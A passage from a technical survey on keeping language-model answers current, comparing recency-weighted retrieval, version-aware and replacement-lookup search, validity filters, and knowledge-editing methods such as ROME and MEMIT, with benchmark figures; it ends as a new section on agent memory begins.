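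Part of the reason, as *TEMPS* (2026) points out, is that nobody trained the language models behind these embeddings to distinguish between times. When Ouyang and colleagues tested retrieval without adjusting for date, it found outdated passages slightly more often than current ones.

An old page can also match the question better than a new one. For example, the question "Who is the mayor?" is closer in wording to an old directory entry that reads "The mayor is A" than to a recent news story that begins "B was sworn in on Monday".

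### Adding a score for age

The usual correction gives newer passages extra points. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, uses this formula:

$$\text{score} = a \times \text{similarity} + (1-a) \times 2^{-\text{age}/T}$$

$T$ is the half-life, the time it takes for the age term to halve, and $a$ sets how much similarity counts. Grofsky's defaults are $a = 0.7$ and a half-life of 14 days. With the same $a$ and a half-life of 180 days, two comparisons come out as follows:

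| Passage | Age | Similarity | Age term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update | 30 days | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Page it replaced | 3 years | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Commentary on a statute | 30 days | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| The statute, still in force | 10 years | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

The formula correctly ranks the update above the old page, but it also ranks the commentary above the statute, which is wrong because the statute is the authority and nothing has replaced it. With $a = 0.7$, a brand-new passage can outrank a very old one that is up to 0.43 more similar to the question, and few relevant passages differ that much in similarity.

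Some systems multiply similarity by the age term instead of adding the two. *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO* (2026) compares both methods. Multiplying makes the score depend more on age. The statute would score less than 0.000001 and the commentary 0.67, so a badly chosen half-life would distort the ranking even more.

Grofsky tested the additive formula on 4,500 descriptions of software vulnerabilities, with five questions such as "latest SQL injection vulnerabilities". Similarity alone never put the newest relevant description in the top ten. The default settings did for two questions, and lowering $a$ to 0.3 did for three. The share of on-topic results in the top ten fell from 84% with similarity alone to 76% with the default settings and 68% with $a$ at 0.3.

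Many systems apply an age score only to the passages that similarity search has already selected. In Grofsky's test, the newest relevant description was among the 50 most similar for only one question in five, so reordering those 50 could not have helped with the rest. The age score has to cover the whole collection, or at least a much larger pool of candidates. *TimelyRAG* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its date-based method.

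The settings also don't transfer well between collections. On about 850,000 computer login records, the defaults failed on both test questions, while $a = 0.3$ with a half-life of three days succeeded on both. Tests of two and five questions are too small to give reliable success rates, but they do show that an operator can't copy someone else's settings.

### Matching the half-life to the fact

The change-rate model gives a starting point for the half-life. With a rate of change $h$, the chance that an old statement still holds halves every $\ln 2/h$ years. That is about 3.5 years for mayors, with $h = 0.2$, and about 21 years for laws that last 30 years on average.

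Both passages in a comparison get the same half-life, because the half-life depends on the kind of fact in question. If the update is about a mayor, it outscores the three-year-old page by 0.84 to 0.79. With the 21-year half-life, the statute outscores the commentary by 0.88 to 0.82, and any half-life above about 11 years puts the statute first. For a birthplace, the age term should be 1 for every passage, so that only similarity determines the ranking.

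Defaults in existing software can be far from these values. According to *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO*, the AI agent OpenClaw uses a half-life of 30 days. That may suit a log of recent tasks, but a correct page about the mayor would lose nearly all its recency points within six months.

The decay rate that works best in practice can differ from the one that seems intuitive. In *Chronofy*, Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026) looked for the best rate for each kind of entry in the records of 100 hospital patients. Diagnoses did best with no decay, and laboratory results did best with the fastest, 0.05. The paper suggests a rate of about 5 for vital signs such as blood pressure, but the best rate in the data was 0.001. Retrieval of vital signs was poor at every rate, so 0.001 may not be right either, but the gap is a good reason to measure decay rates instead of relying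 on intuition.

Even a well-chosen half-life describes only the average document of a given kind. If an official register shows that a statute is still in force, the statute's age shouldn't count against it.

### When the newest date wins too easily

An old document is often the best match for a question about the past. Syed and colleagues tested this with 897 questions about news. Favouring recent passages lowered accuracy from 45.0% to 38.1%, while favouring passages close to the date the question was about raised it to 48.8%. The 48.8% result used the correct date for every question. When software had to find the date in the question, it succeeded only 38% of the time, and accuracy fell to 45.9%.

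Language models can also favour new dates without any formula. Many search systems have a model reorder the first results, a step called *reranking*. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested seven models on 129 search questions by adding invented dates to passages:

1. The model ranked 100 passages that had no added dates.
2. The researchers labelled the passage in last place "2025/01/01" and made each higher passage one year older, so that the top one was from 1926.
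3. The model ranked the dated passages again.

Every model's top ten became newer, by an average of 0.8 years (Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters) to 4.8 years (Llama 3 with 8 billion). Each place in the list is worth one year, so a shift of 4.8 years means that the new top ten came from places 4.8 lower on average. A model that sorted entirely by date would have shifted the top ten by 90 years.

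In another test, Fang and colleagues asked four of the models to choose the more relevant of two passages that human judges had rated equally. The researchers then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again.

| Model | Choices reversed |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 25.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% |

These results suggest that models do not always favour the old version of a fact. A model relying on memory may name the former mayor, while a reranker given dated passages may rank a page higher because its date label is recent. Both tendencies can affect the same system. The second is easy to exploit, since a trivial edit can give an old page a new "last updated" date.

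The size of the effect is less certain, because both tests count any instability as a preference for newer passages. The oldest dates started at the top of the list, so a random reshuffle would also have made the top ten newer. In the choices between two equal passages, any reversed choice was a switch to the newer one. Fang and colleagues didn't run a comparison with the same date on every passage. Some of the 8.9% for the larger Qwen model could therefore be the general instability that Zahran and colleagues measured at about 7%. The 25.2% for Llama is harder to explain that way. All seven models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

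Web search engines may add a similar preference. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tests models on questions about statutes. When the models searched the web, they scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher on questions about the law since late 2014 than on questions about earlier law. The difference was not significant when they answered from memory or from a curated collection.

### Following the link from the old document to its replacement

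A document that overrides another often uses different words. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) gives an example from software security. An engineer asks, "Is the prototype pollution vulnerability in lodash still unpatched?" (lodash is a widely used code library). The report that disclosed the vulnerability matches the question almost word for word and states that no fix exists. A release note from two months later announces a fix in version 4.17.12, but it ranks 420th of 2,300 documents by similarity to the question.

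The wording differs systematically. In 159 real pairs of vulnerability reports and release notes, no release note contained the vulnerability's official identifier. Similarly, courts write "we overrule" when they overturn an earlier case, while lawyers ask whether that case is "still good law".

Larger embedding models don't solve this problem. As one family of models grew from 33 million to 335 million parameters, the share of questions for which the right release note ranked in the top five fell from 26% to 21%. A model that is better at matching meaning may match the question even more closely to the old report.

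Bacellar's method uses the old document as a stepping stone:

1. Search in the ordinary way, which usually finds the old document.
2. Take its identifier, such as the vulnerability number, and look up later documents filed under the same identifier.
3. Put the documents that nothing has replaced at the top of the results.

For a mayor, the identifier would be the office. A search returns the directory page that names A, and a lookup under "mayor of this town" then returns the report of B's swearing-in.

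The figures below are the percentage of questions for which the overriding document was in the top five.

| Collection | Questions | Keyword search | Similarity search | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities and fixes | 159 | 13.8% | 27.0% | 97.5% |
| US Supreme Court cases and the rulings that overturned them | 122 | 89.3% | 17.2% | 92.6% |
| Drug labels and recall notices | 500 | 0.4% | 6.4% | 77.4% |

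Ordinary keyword search did nearly as well as the two-stage method on court cases, because an opinion that overturns an earlier case names that case. An operator whose documents also name what they replace may not need a more elaborate method.

The large gains partly follow from the design. The collections already linked each old document to its replacement, so the method succeeded whenever the initial search found the right old document. Bacellar breaks the chance of success into three parts, which is useful for tracing failures:

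$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{old document found}) \times P(\text{right chain chosen}) \times P(\text{current document identified})$$

Failures on the drug test occur mainly at the first step, because the questions name a medical condition instead of a drug and several drugs treat the same condition. The later steps become harder when one identifier covers several unrelated matters. In a simulated collection with this problem, choosing by identifier and date succeeded on 65% of the hardest questions, and adding explicit rules about what overrides what raised this to 78%.

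A more basic problem with the drug test is that its questions ask whether a drug is "still approved", but a recall usually removes particular batches from sale and leaves the approval in place. The 77.4% therefore measures how often the system found the notice, not how often the notice would have supported a correct answer.

Bacellar also gave the retrieved security documents to GPT-4o-mini and asked whether each vulnerability had a fix. The model wrongly answered that there was no fix 39% of the time with similarity search and 16% of the time with the two-stage method. However, every vulnerability in the test had a fix, so a system that always answered "yes" would have got a perfect score. A fair test also needs vulnerabilities without fixes, just as a test of changed facts needs unchanged facts as controls.

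Ahmed and colleagues tried a simpler formula that ranks documents by relevance, recency and signs that they have been replaced. When the dates were accurate, the formula reduced the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned, with reductions of 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points.

### Indexing every version separately

Some questions are about an older version, for which the newest documentation would give the wrong answer. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Version 2.1 added a setting called "bias" to one of the library's components. When a user asks for the setting's default value in version 2.0, an ordinary search ranks the 2.0 page last of seven, because only the later pages describe the setting. The search therefore gives the model pages about a setting that version 2.0 doesn't have.

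VersionRAG labels every passage with its document and version, and stores the versions in order. A language model classifies each question as being about content, the list of versions or a change. For a question about content, VersionRAG searches only the passages from the right version.

To answer questions about changes, VersionRAG compares each pair of consecutive versions in advance and stores descriptions of the differences as searchable entries. It does this because the documents may not describe the changes. If a feature appears in the manual for version 6 but not in the one for version 5, the fact that version 6 introduced it may not be stated in either manual.

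Stuhlmann and colleagues tested the system with four language models on 869 questions about software documentation and 547 about amended British laws.

| System | Software, accuracy | Law, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary similarity search | 34–58% | 21–26% |
| TG-RAG, which organises facts by date | 34–52% | 13–32% |
| VersionRAG without stored changes | 79–87% | 65–70% |
| VersionRAG | 84–94% | 68–75% |

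With GPT-5.4-mini, the full system reached 94.4% on software questions, compared with 40.5% for ordinary search. Most of the gain came from the version labels. A filter on those labels alone scored 85.5%, close to the 86.1% for VersionRAG without stored changes on the same index. An operator could therefore start with the filter and add the stored changes only if users ask when things changed. The stored changes raised this model's accuracy from 59% to 86% on changes that the documentation doesn't announce.

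The date-based system, TG-RAG, did poorly partly because software release dates don't always follow version order. Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day, and the documentation for 3.6.15 is newer than that for 3.8.10, so sorting by date would put those versions in the wrong order. This can't be the whole explanation, because TG-RAG also did badly on the laws, whose versions do have dates. Stuhlmann and colleagues didn't tune it for either collection.

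Missing versions make VersionRAG less precise. When only 26% of the versions remained, it named the exact version that introduced a change in 20% of cases, but it still placed the change between the right two surviving versions in 85%. It assumes that versions form a single line, which isn't true of software with several branches in use at once. It also can't yet convert a date in a question into a version number, so a question about "the rule in March 2023" needs an extra step.

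### Filtering by what is in force

A system can remove documents that don't apply instead of only ranking them lower for their age. The argument for removal is that other signals can outweigh a low age score. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system in China that takes this approach with about 73,000 official documents. When a document arrives, software extracts its issuer, dates, region and links to earlier versions, and people review the results. The system then excludes documents that have expired or that apply elsewhere before it ranks the rest.

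The company that sells this system compared it with a hosted search service that has no such rules. On 200 questions, the system scored 97.7 out of 100 and the service scored 88.1. The two also used different language models and search methods, so the filter may account for only part of the gap.

A filter can also turn a labelling error into a missing document. Suppose a share $q$ of questions concern a document that something has replaced, and without the filter the old version would cause a wrong answer in a share $s$ of those cases. If the records include a share $r$ of the replacements, and wrong labels remove the right document for a share $e$ of all questions, the net gain is roughly

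$$q\,s\,r - e$$

With $q = 0.2$, $s = 0.3$ and $r = 0.9$, the filter prevents errors on 5.4% of questions, far more than the 1% lost to bad labels. If only 2% of questions concern replaced documents, it prevents errors on about 0.5%, so the same 1% loss makes the system slightly worse overall. The Chinese system limits this risk by excluding a document only on the basis of a high-confidence label. Otherwise, the label only affects the document's rank.

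The operator also has to decide which date to use. A law passed in March may take effect in July, and the official database may not record it until August. A filter that uses the publication date would apply the law four months early. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* separates when a rule is in force from when the official system recorded it.

### Testing whether the evidence fits the date

An ordinary relevance score doesn't show whether the retrieved passages come from the right period. *TEMPO* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) measures this separately, in a benchmark of 1,730 questions from the site Stack Exchange on subjects from history to cryptocurrency. For questions that compare two periods, the score is the share of those periods that the top ten passages cover. If someone asks how privacy law has changed since 2018 and all ten passages describe the present, the score is 50%.

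On this measure, the best of 12 retrieval systems covered 72% of the required periods. The system with the best ordinary ranking score, 32 out of 100, covered 71%, but a language model judge rated only 41% of its top ten passages as relevant to the time in question. Removing phrases such as "since 2017" from the questions lowered ranking scores by only about 2 points on average, which suggests that these systems make little use of such phrases.

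A model can answer worse with poorly chosen documents than with none. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 77.3 out of 100 without documents, 75.6 with passages from the top-ranked system and 80.5 with the correct documents. Abdallah and colleagues suspect that passages from the wrong period mislead the model, but irrelevant passages of any kind could have the same effect, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

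TEMPO's questions are harder than most questions about changed facts, and many are about events before 1900. An operator can run a simpler version of the test by recording, for a sample of questions, whether the current document reached the model and how many of the other passages were out of date for the question. If the current document is missing, the search needs work. If the model received it and still answered wrongly, the problem is how the model handles a mix of current and outdated passages.

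### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Age score | A reliable date on every passage and a half-life for each kind of fact | Buries old documents that still apply, and rewards old text with a new date |
| Reranking by a language model that reads the dates | Dates in the text | May favour a new label regardless of content, by an amount that varies between models |
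| Ranking by closeness to the date in question | A date that software can find in the question | Has no effect when the question gives no usable date |
| Filter by version or period in force | Version labels, or dates on which each document took effect and ended | Removes the right document if its label is wrong |
| Lookup of replacements | Links or shared identifiers between old and new documents | Misses unrecorded replacements, and can mistake a related document for a replacement |
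| Stored changes between versions | Every version, in the right order | Becomes less precise when versions are missing |

Vietnam's 2025 reform shows why a record of replacements is better than dates alone. A filter that removed every page from before July 2025 would also remove correct information about the 34 provinces whose names are still in use. An age score would have the same problem to a lesser degree. The official conversion table avoids this problem because it records which units were replaced.

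Most towns don't publish a table like that for their mayors. For those towns, a lookup by office combined with an age score with a half-life of a few years is a reasonable start, as long as the score covers the whole collection. For birthplaces and other permanent facts, the age score should be off, and a person should check any new page that contradicts the old ones.

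## Writing the new fact into the weights

Retrieving a current page leaves the old answer in the model's weights, so the system needs the page again every time someone asks. Knowledge editing instead writes the new fact into the weights, which requires access to them. It is mainly for facts the model never learned. If the model has learned the new answer but still favours the old one, adding a date to the question may be enough.

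### How ROME changes one fact

Many current methods descend from ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for where a model retrieves a fact. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Using a form of activation patching, they added noise to the subject's name in prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which usually makes the model answer wrongly. They then restored one activation at a time from a run without noise and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned.

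Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that position, restoring a feed-forward output recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring an attention output recovered only 1.6.

ROME therefore treats a weight matrix $W$ in one middle feed-forward part as a lookup table that turns a key $k$ into a value $Wk$. To make B the mayor of a town:

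1. **Form the key.** Run short texts that end in the town's name, and average the vectors that reach $W$ at the name's last token. Call the result $k_*$.
2. **Form the value.** Search for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model complete "The mayor of this town is" with B, while "This town is a" continues as before.
3. **Update the matrix** so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$, with as little change as possible for other keys:

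$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here $\hat W$ is the new matrix, $\top$ turns a column into a row, and $v_* - Wk_*$ is the difference between the wanted and current outputs. $C$ is the sum of $kk^{\top}$ over keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and shows which directions ordinary keys use. The change is called "rank-one" because it is a single column times a row.

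Multiplying out gives $\hat Wk_* = v_*$, as intended. For any other key $k$, the output moves by the same gap times

$$s(k) = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

which is 1 for the edited key and should be close to 0 for unrelated ones. A reworded question that still names the town has nearly the same key, so the edit should carry over. "Which office does B hold?" has a different subject and a different key, so the edit should barely affect it. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that each direction needs its own edit.

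"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested ROME, a method for editing a fact in a model's weights, on invented changes such as moving a landmark to another city. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one for 100% of the original prompts and 96.4% of rewordings. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the correct answer was more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing.

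### From one edit to thousands

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed from ROME, handles many facts at once. ROME forces one new fact to fit exactly, while MEMIT finds the best compromise between all the new facts and the existing ones:

$$\Delta = RK_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

$\Delta$ is the change to a layer's matrix. $K_1$ has one column for each new fact's key, and the matching column of $R$ is the gap between the wanted and current outputs. $C_0$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant (typically 15,000) that sets how strongly the edit protects old facts.

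MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. It calculates the total change needed at layer 8, then edits the layers in order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. Each edit alters the inputs to later layers, so MEMIT recomputes the activations after each one.

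After 10,000 real facts were written into its weights in one batch, GPT-J gave the new answer for 96.7% of the original prompts and 89.7% of rewordings. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 26.6%. When ROME was applied 10,000 times in a row instead, accuracy was 21.0% on the new facts and 0.9% on the unrelated ones.

Much of the work since then tries to prevent this damage. *AlphaEdit* (2024) multiplies each change by a matrix $P$ chosen so that $PK_0 = 0$, where $K_0$ contains the keys of facts to preserve. Then $(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$, so those facts should stay unchanged. The guarantee is weaker in practice because $P$ is computed from a sample of keys and is only approximate. *BetaEdit* (2026) found that the disturbance to old facts grows with the number of edits and often exceeds MEMIT's. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points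 out that the projection can also weaken the edit itself when the edited fact's key resembles the protected keys.

Other recent methods choose different layers for each fact. *HiEdit* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to learn which layers to choose. *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical measure of dependence, and reports up to 14% better average accuracy than existing methods without needing a store of old facts. *UltraEdit* (2025) reports stable performance over 2 million edits, although its developers did not have a language model judge the answers at that scale because of the cost.

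*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) removes one source of decay entirely. After each new edit, its method produces exactly the same model as applying all the edits so far in a single batch. Judging the method therefore means judging batch editing, including whether its edits survive ordinary use.

### Guided scoring and free answers

The high success rates above come from tests that make the task easier than real use. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, identify two main problems. Many tests feed the model the correct answer one token at a time, so an early mistake can't lead to others. They also stop the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides any errors after that point. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends, produced "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". These tests would have counted only the first two words.

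Yang and colleagues edited models on questions they had answered wrongly, then let them answer freely and had another model judge the results. Across six methods, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters averaged 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier studies. The results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters include FT-M, a restricted form of fine-tuning, and WISE, which stores edits in a separate memory:

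| Method | Guided score, one edit | Free answer, one edit | Free answer, reworded question | Free answer after 1,000 edits in sequence | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 57.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 56.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FT-M | 100.0% | 56.0% | 57.6% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 13.8% | 7.2% | 10.4% |

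Some of the loss on single edits may be harmless. An answer that repeats the right name three times is clumsy, but a person can still use it, and software could keep only the first line. The collapse after 1,000 edits is more serious because the models also lost nearly all their answers to unrelated questions. MEMIT did best when it made all the edits at once, but no combination of method and batch size reached 30% for 1,000 edits.

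At the mayor's rate of change, about 200 offices in a town directory of 1,000 would change hands each year. An operator who edited the same model after every change would reach 1,000 edits in five years. It is safer to keep the original weights and apply the whole current list to them in one batch at each update.

### What a new prime minister changes

On March 14, 2025, Mark Carney succeeded Justin Trudeau as prime minister of Canada. An editor would change one statement, but several other answers depend on it, and some that look related should stay the same. These are the right answers for late March 2025:

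| Question | Answer before the change | Answer after it | Relation to the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is prime minister of Canada? | Trudeau | Carney | The edit itself |
| Which public office does Mark Carney hold? | None | Prime minister | Follows in the reverse direction |
| Where was Canada's prime minister born? | Ottawa | Fort Smith | Follows, using a fact about Carney |
| Who leads the government of the country whose capital is Ottawa? | Trudeau | Carney | Follows, using a fact about Canada |
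| Who is Canada's finance minister? | LeBlanc | Champagne | Changed the same day but doesn't follow |
| Who was prime minister of Canada in 2020? | Trudeau | Trudeau | Must not change |
| Which party governs Canada? | Liberal | Liberal | Must not change |
| Who is Canada's head of state? | Charles III | Charles III | Must not change |
| Who led the Bank of England in 2014? | Carney | Carney | Must not change |
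| Who is prime minister of Australia? | Albanese | Albanese | Must not change |

The finance minister needs a separate edit, which can interfere with the first. In ROME and MEMIT, the key depends only on the subject, so two facts about Canada share a key. If MEMIT receives both edits in one batch, its formula moves the output toward the average of their value vectors, which may not produce either name reliably. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) proposes a method for editing several facts about one subject. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the method's overall score was 67.3% after 20 consecutive edits and 59.2% after 40.

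Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested such consequences systematically with a benchmark called RippleEdits, described in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. It covers logical implications, two kinds of two-step question, other names for the subject, and two kinds of fact that should stay the same. They counted only edits that worked, and only questions for which the model already knew the supporting facts. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and the older method MEND scored between 38% and 66% on average. Other names for the subject caused little trouble, but logical implications and two-step questions were much harder.

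Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. When the prompt stated it in a sentence beginning "Imagine that", LLaMA with 7 billion parameters scored 29 points higher on average than after a ROME edit. But prompting didn't fully solve the problem either. For recent facts, GPT-3 correctly answered every question of one two-step type but only 33% of the questions about logical implications, partly because it often declined to answer.

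Edited models do worse as questions require more steps, according to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), which cites MQuAKE, a benchmark of two- to four-step questions. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to update the facts that an edit implies. Such rules should help a model update the office Carney holds, but no rule could derive who the new finance minister is.

RippleEdits has no category for who held an office in the past, which is a serious gap when facts change. MEMIT's definition of a valid set of edits doesn't allow two different answers for the same subject and relation. An editor could try to treat "prime minister in 2020" and "prime minister in 2025" as separate relations, but the two relations would still share a key.

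### Whether the old answer is still there

An edit that outweighs the old fact without removing it could fail if the balance between them changes. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this by setting some of the edited weights to zero. They used 3,000 edits to choose which weights to zero, then zeroed the same weights after edits to other facts. Zeroing 4.5% to 15.3% of one edited layer's weights made the original answer more probable again for 68% to 82% of these other edits, across three models and both ROME and MEMIT.

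The chosen weights can't have stored the original answers to facts that played no part in choosing them, so most of those answers must have survived elsewhere in the model. The unseen edits involved the same ten kinds of fact, so the result may not extend to other kinds. Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edit produces an exaggerated signal that later attention layers favour over the old fact. In GPT-2 XL, the original answers had an average probability of 0.045 before editing, while the replacements had 0.87 after editing with ROME.

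When users mention a former office-holder, an edited model can return to its old answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, edited a model to name Donald Trump as US president instead of Joe Biden. The model gave the new answer, but went back to Biden when the prompt also included "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" They tested adding similar questions, repetitions of the old name, and short Wikipedia summaries about the old answer. With the summaries, Llama 3 returned to its old answer in 55% of cases after editing with ROME, 53% with MEMIT and 73% with AlphaEdit.

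Those percentages don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because Xie and colleagues kept only prompts that had already brought back the old answer after an edit by ROME, MEMIT or MEND. However, AlphaEdit wasn't used to select the prompts, and its edits still failed on many of them. People naturally ask "Is A still mayor?" after an election, and a search can easily return an old profile of A. An edited model therefore still needs a document store without outdated pages.

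Later training can also undo an edit. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited several models and then fine-tuned them on unrelated reasoning questions. One training method was LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest fixed. The figures measure how often the new answer was more probable than the old one, for 1,000 edits from the dataset that ROME's developers built.

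| Model and editing method | Later training | Before it | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | All weights | 100% | 22% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | All weights | 93% | 93% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | LoRA | 99% | 52% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | LoRA | 98% | 100% |

In Meng and colleagues' original test, GPT-2 XL preferred the replacement answers 22% of the time before any editing. A fall to 22% therefore suggests that the old preferences returned almost completely. MEMIT's edits survived the same training, and AlphaEdit's survived in GPT-J, so an operator can't predict the outcome from the method alone.

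*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that when models lost an edit, they typically produced related words rather than the old answer. It also found that freezing layers can protect an edit but makes new material harder to learn. The simplest precaution is to edit after fine-tuning.

### Training further on changed facts

An engineer can also continue training the model on text that states the new facts, instead of calculating a change to particular weights. *Carpe Diem* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach early on with EvolvingQA, a benchmark built from successive versions of Wikipedia. The continued-training methods it tested had trouble replacing outdated facts, particularly numbers and dates. The researchers attribute this to small gradients, which determine how far each training step moves the weights. The new text also has to compete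 with the many older documents in the original training data.

One response is to write more text about the new fact and train a model on it. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), a language model plans different types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then writes and revises them. Each document begins with a special tag that the trained model isn't taught to produce. Without such precautions, the trained model brought up the new fact in answers to unrelated questions. In the prime minister example, the documents would also need to describe Trudeau's years in office, so that the model doesn't learn Carney's name as the answer for every year.

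### Editing, training and retrieval on the same events

In *RAG or Learning?* (ACL 2026), Liu, Cao and Li compared all three approaches on real changes. They used language models to extract 513 facts from Wikipedia, covering January 2024 to October 2025 and ten areas such as company leadership, sport and economic policy. Each fact has a subject, a relation, an answer and a date. Between January and June 2024, for example, the title of world's richest person passed from Elon Musk to Bernard Arnault, then to Jeff Bezos, back to Arnault and back to Musk.

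The test has five kinds of question:

- 111 about events before 2024
- 513 that need one dated fact, such as who was richest on August 20, 2025
- 218 that need several dates, such as everyone who was richest at some point in 2024
- 59 that combine facts about several subjects
- 817 from TruthfulQA, to check for damage to general knowledge

The figures are the percentages of exactly matching answers for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, whose training data ended in December 2023.

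| Method | Before 2024 | One dated fact | Several dates | Several subjects | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46.0 | 11.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 45.5 |
| ROME | 10.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 44.9 |
| MEMIT | 25.2 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 42.6 |
| WISE | 46.9 | 11.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 46.5 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 35.1 | 71.2 | 4.1 | 10.2 | 40.3 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 10.8 | 80.3 | 39.9 | 17.0 | 45.4 |
| Retrieval with follow-up searches | 6.3 | 64.5 | 47.3 | 32.2 | 48.0 |
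| Chronos | 50.5 | 92.4 | 63.8 | 61.0 | 50.6 |

ROME and MEMIT did worse than no update, even on the facts they were supposed to add, partly because many of the edits gave one subject different answers for different dates. WISE did little damage but added almost nothing. When asked who was richest on five dates in early 2024, the model edited with WISE answered Musk every time.

The model fine-tuned with LoRA learned most of the individual facts but could rarely combine them. It scored 71.2% on questions that needed one fact and 4.1% on those that needed several dates, a weakness similar to the two-step failures in RippleEdits. It also lost about 11 points on older events and 5 on general questions.

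Ordinary retrieval was better on all the recent questions. It scored poorly on older events because the prompt restricted the model to the retrieved facts, and the store contained nothing from before 2024. The weights hadn't changed, so the model hadn't forgotten those events. Letting it use its memory for earlier dates would probably recover much of the loss.

Chronos, the researchers' own system, identifies the people or things in a question and the period it covers, then ranks facts by similarity and by closeness to that period. It arranges them in a timeline, prompts the model to add older events from memory, and fills gaps with another search or further facts from the model. The model then answers from the full timeline and from separate timelines for each person or thing. With GPT-4o, removing the step that adds older events cut accuracy on pre-2024 questions from 64.0% to 6.3%.

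The comparison favours retrieval because the retrieval store contained short, dated facts rather than many web pages that mostly repeat an old answer. The study also tested editing and fine-tuning on only one small model. A difference of a few points on the 59 multi-subject questions could be chance, but retrieval's advantage on questions that need several dates is too large to explain by chance.

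*WikiBigEdit* (2025) also found, across five models, that retrieval was more accurate than LoRA for a long series of real updates. Retrieval roughly doubled the processing time for each question, which could matter to a service that handles many questions.

### When to edit instead of supplying a document

Editing makes most sense when the system can't supply the new fact as text in the prompt, such as a small model on a device with no search or a program whose prompts nobody can change. It is best suited to a few facts with short answers, in a model that only has to answer questions about the present and won't be trained further. Saving time is a weak reason to edit one fact, because a sentence in the prompt takes very little time to process.

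Based on the evidence from Liu and colleagues, LoRA is a better candidate than ROME or MEMIT for updating hundreds of facts that users ask about one at a time. If users also ask about the past, or about the consequences of a change, a dated document is the better choice. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) describes one hybrid, which retrieves the new fact and lowers the old answer's probability while the model generates its reply. An operator would have to turn off this suppression for questions about earlier years.

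Before releasing an edited model, a tester should ask it every kind of question in the Canadian example, plus some that name the old holder, and let it answer freely. The operator should also keep the original weights in case an edit is wrong. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) offers a way to undo chosen edits and keep the rest, but rebuilding from the original weights with a corrected list of edits is simpler and doesn't depend on the reversal working.

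## Keeping an agent's own notes current

Some facts an assistant needs, such as where a user lives, are not in its training data or any public document. The user may mention such a fact only once, so the system has to write it down.

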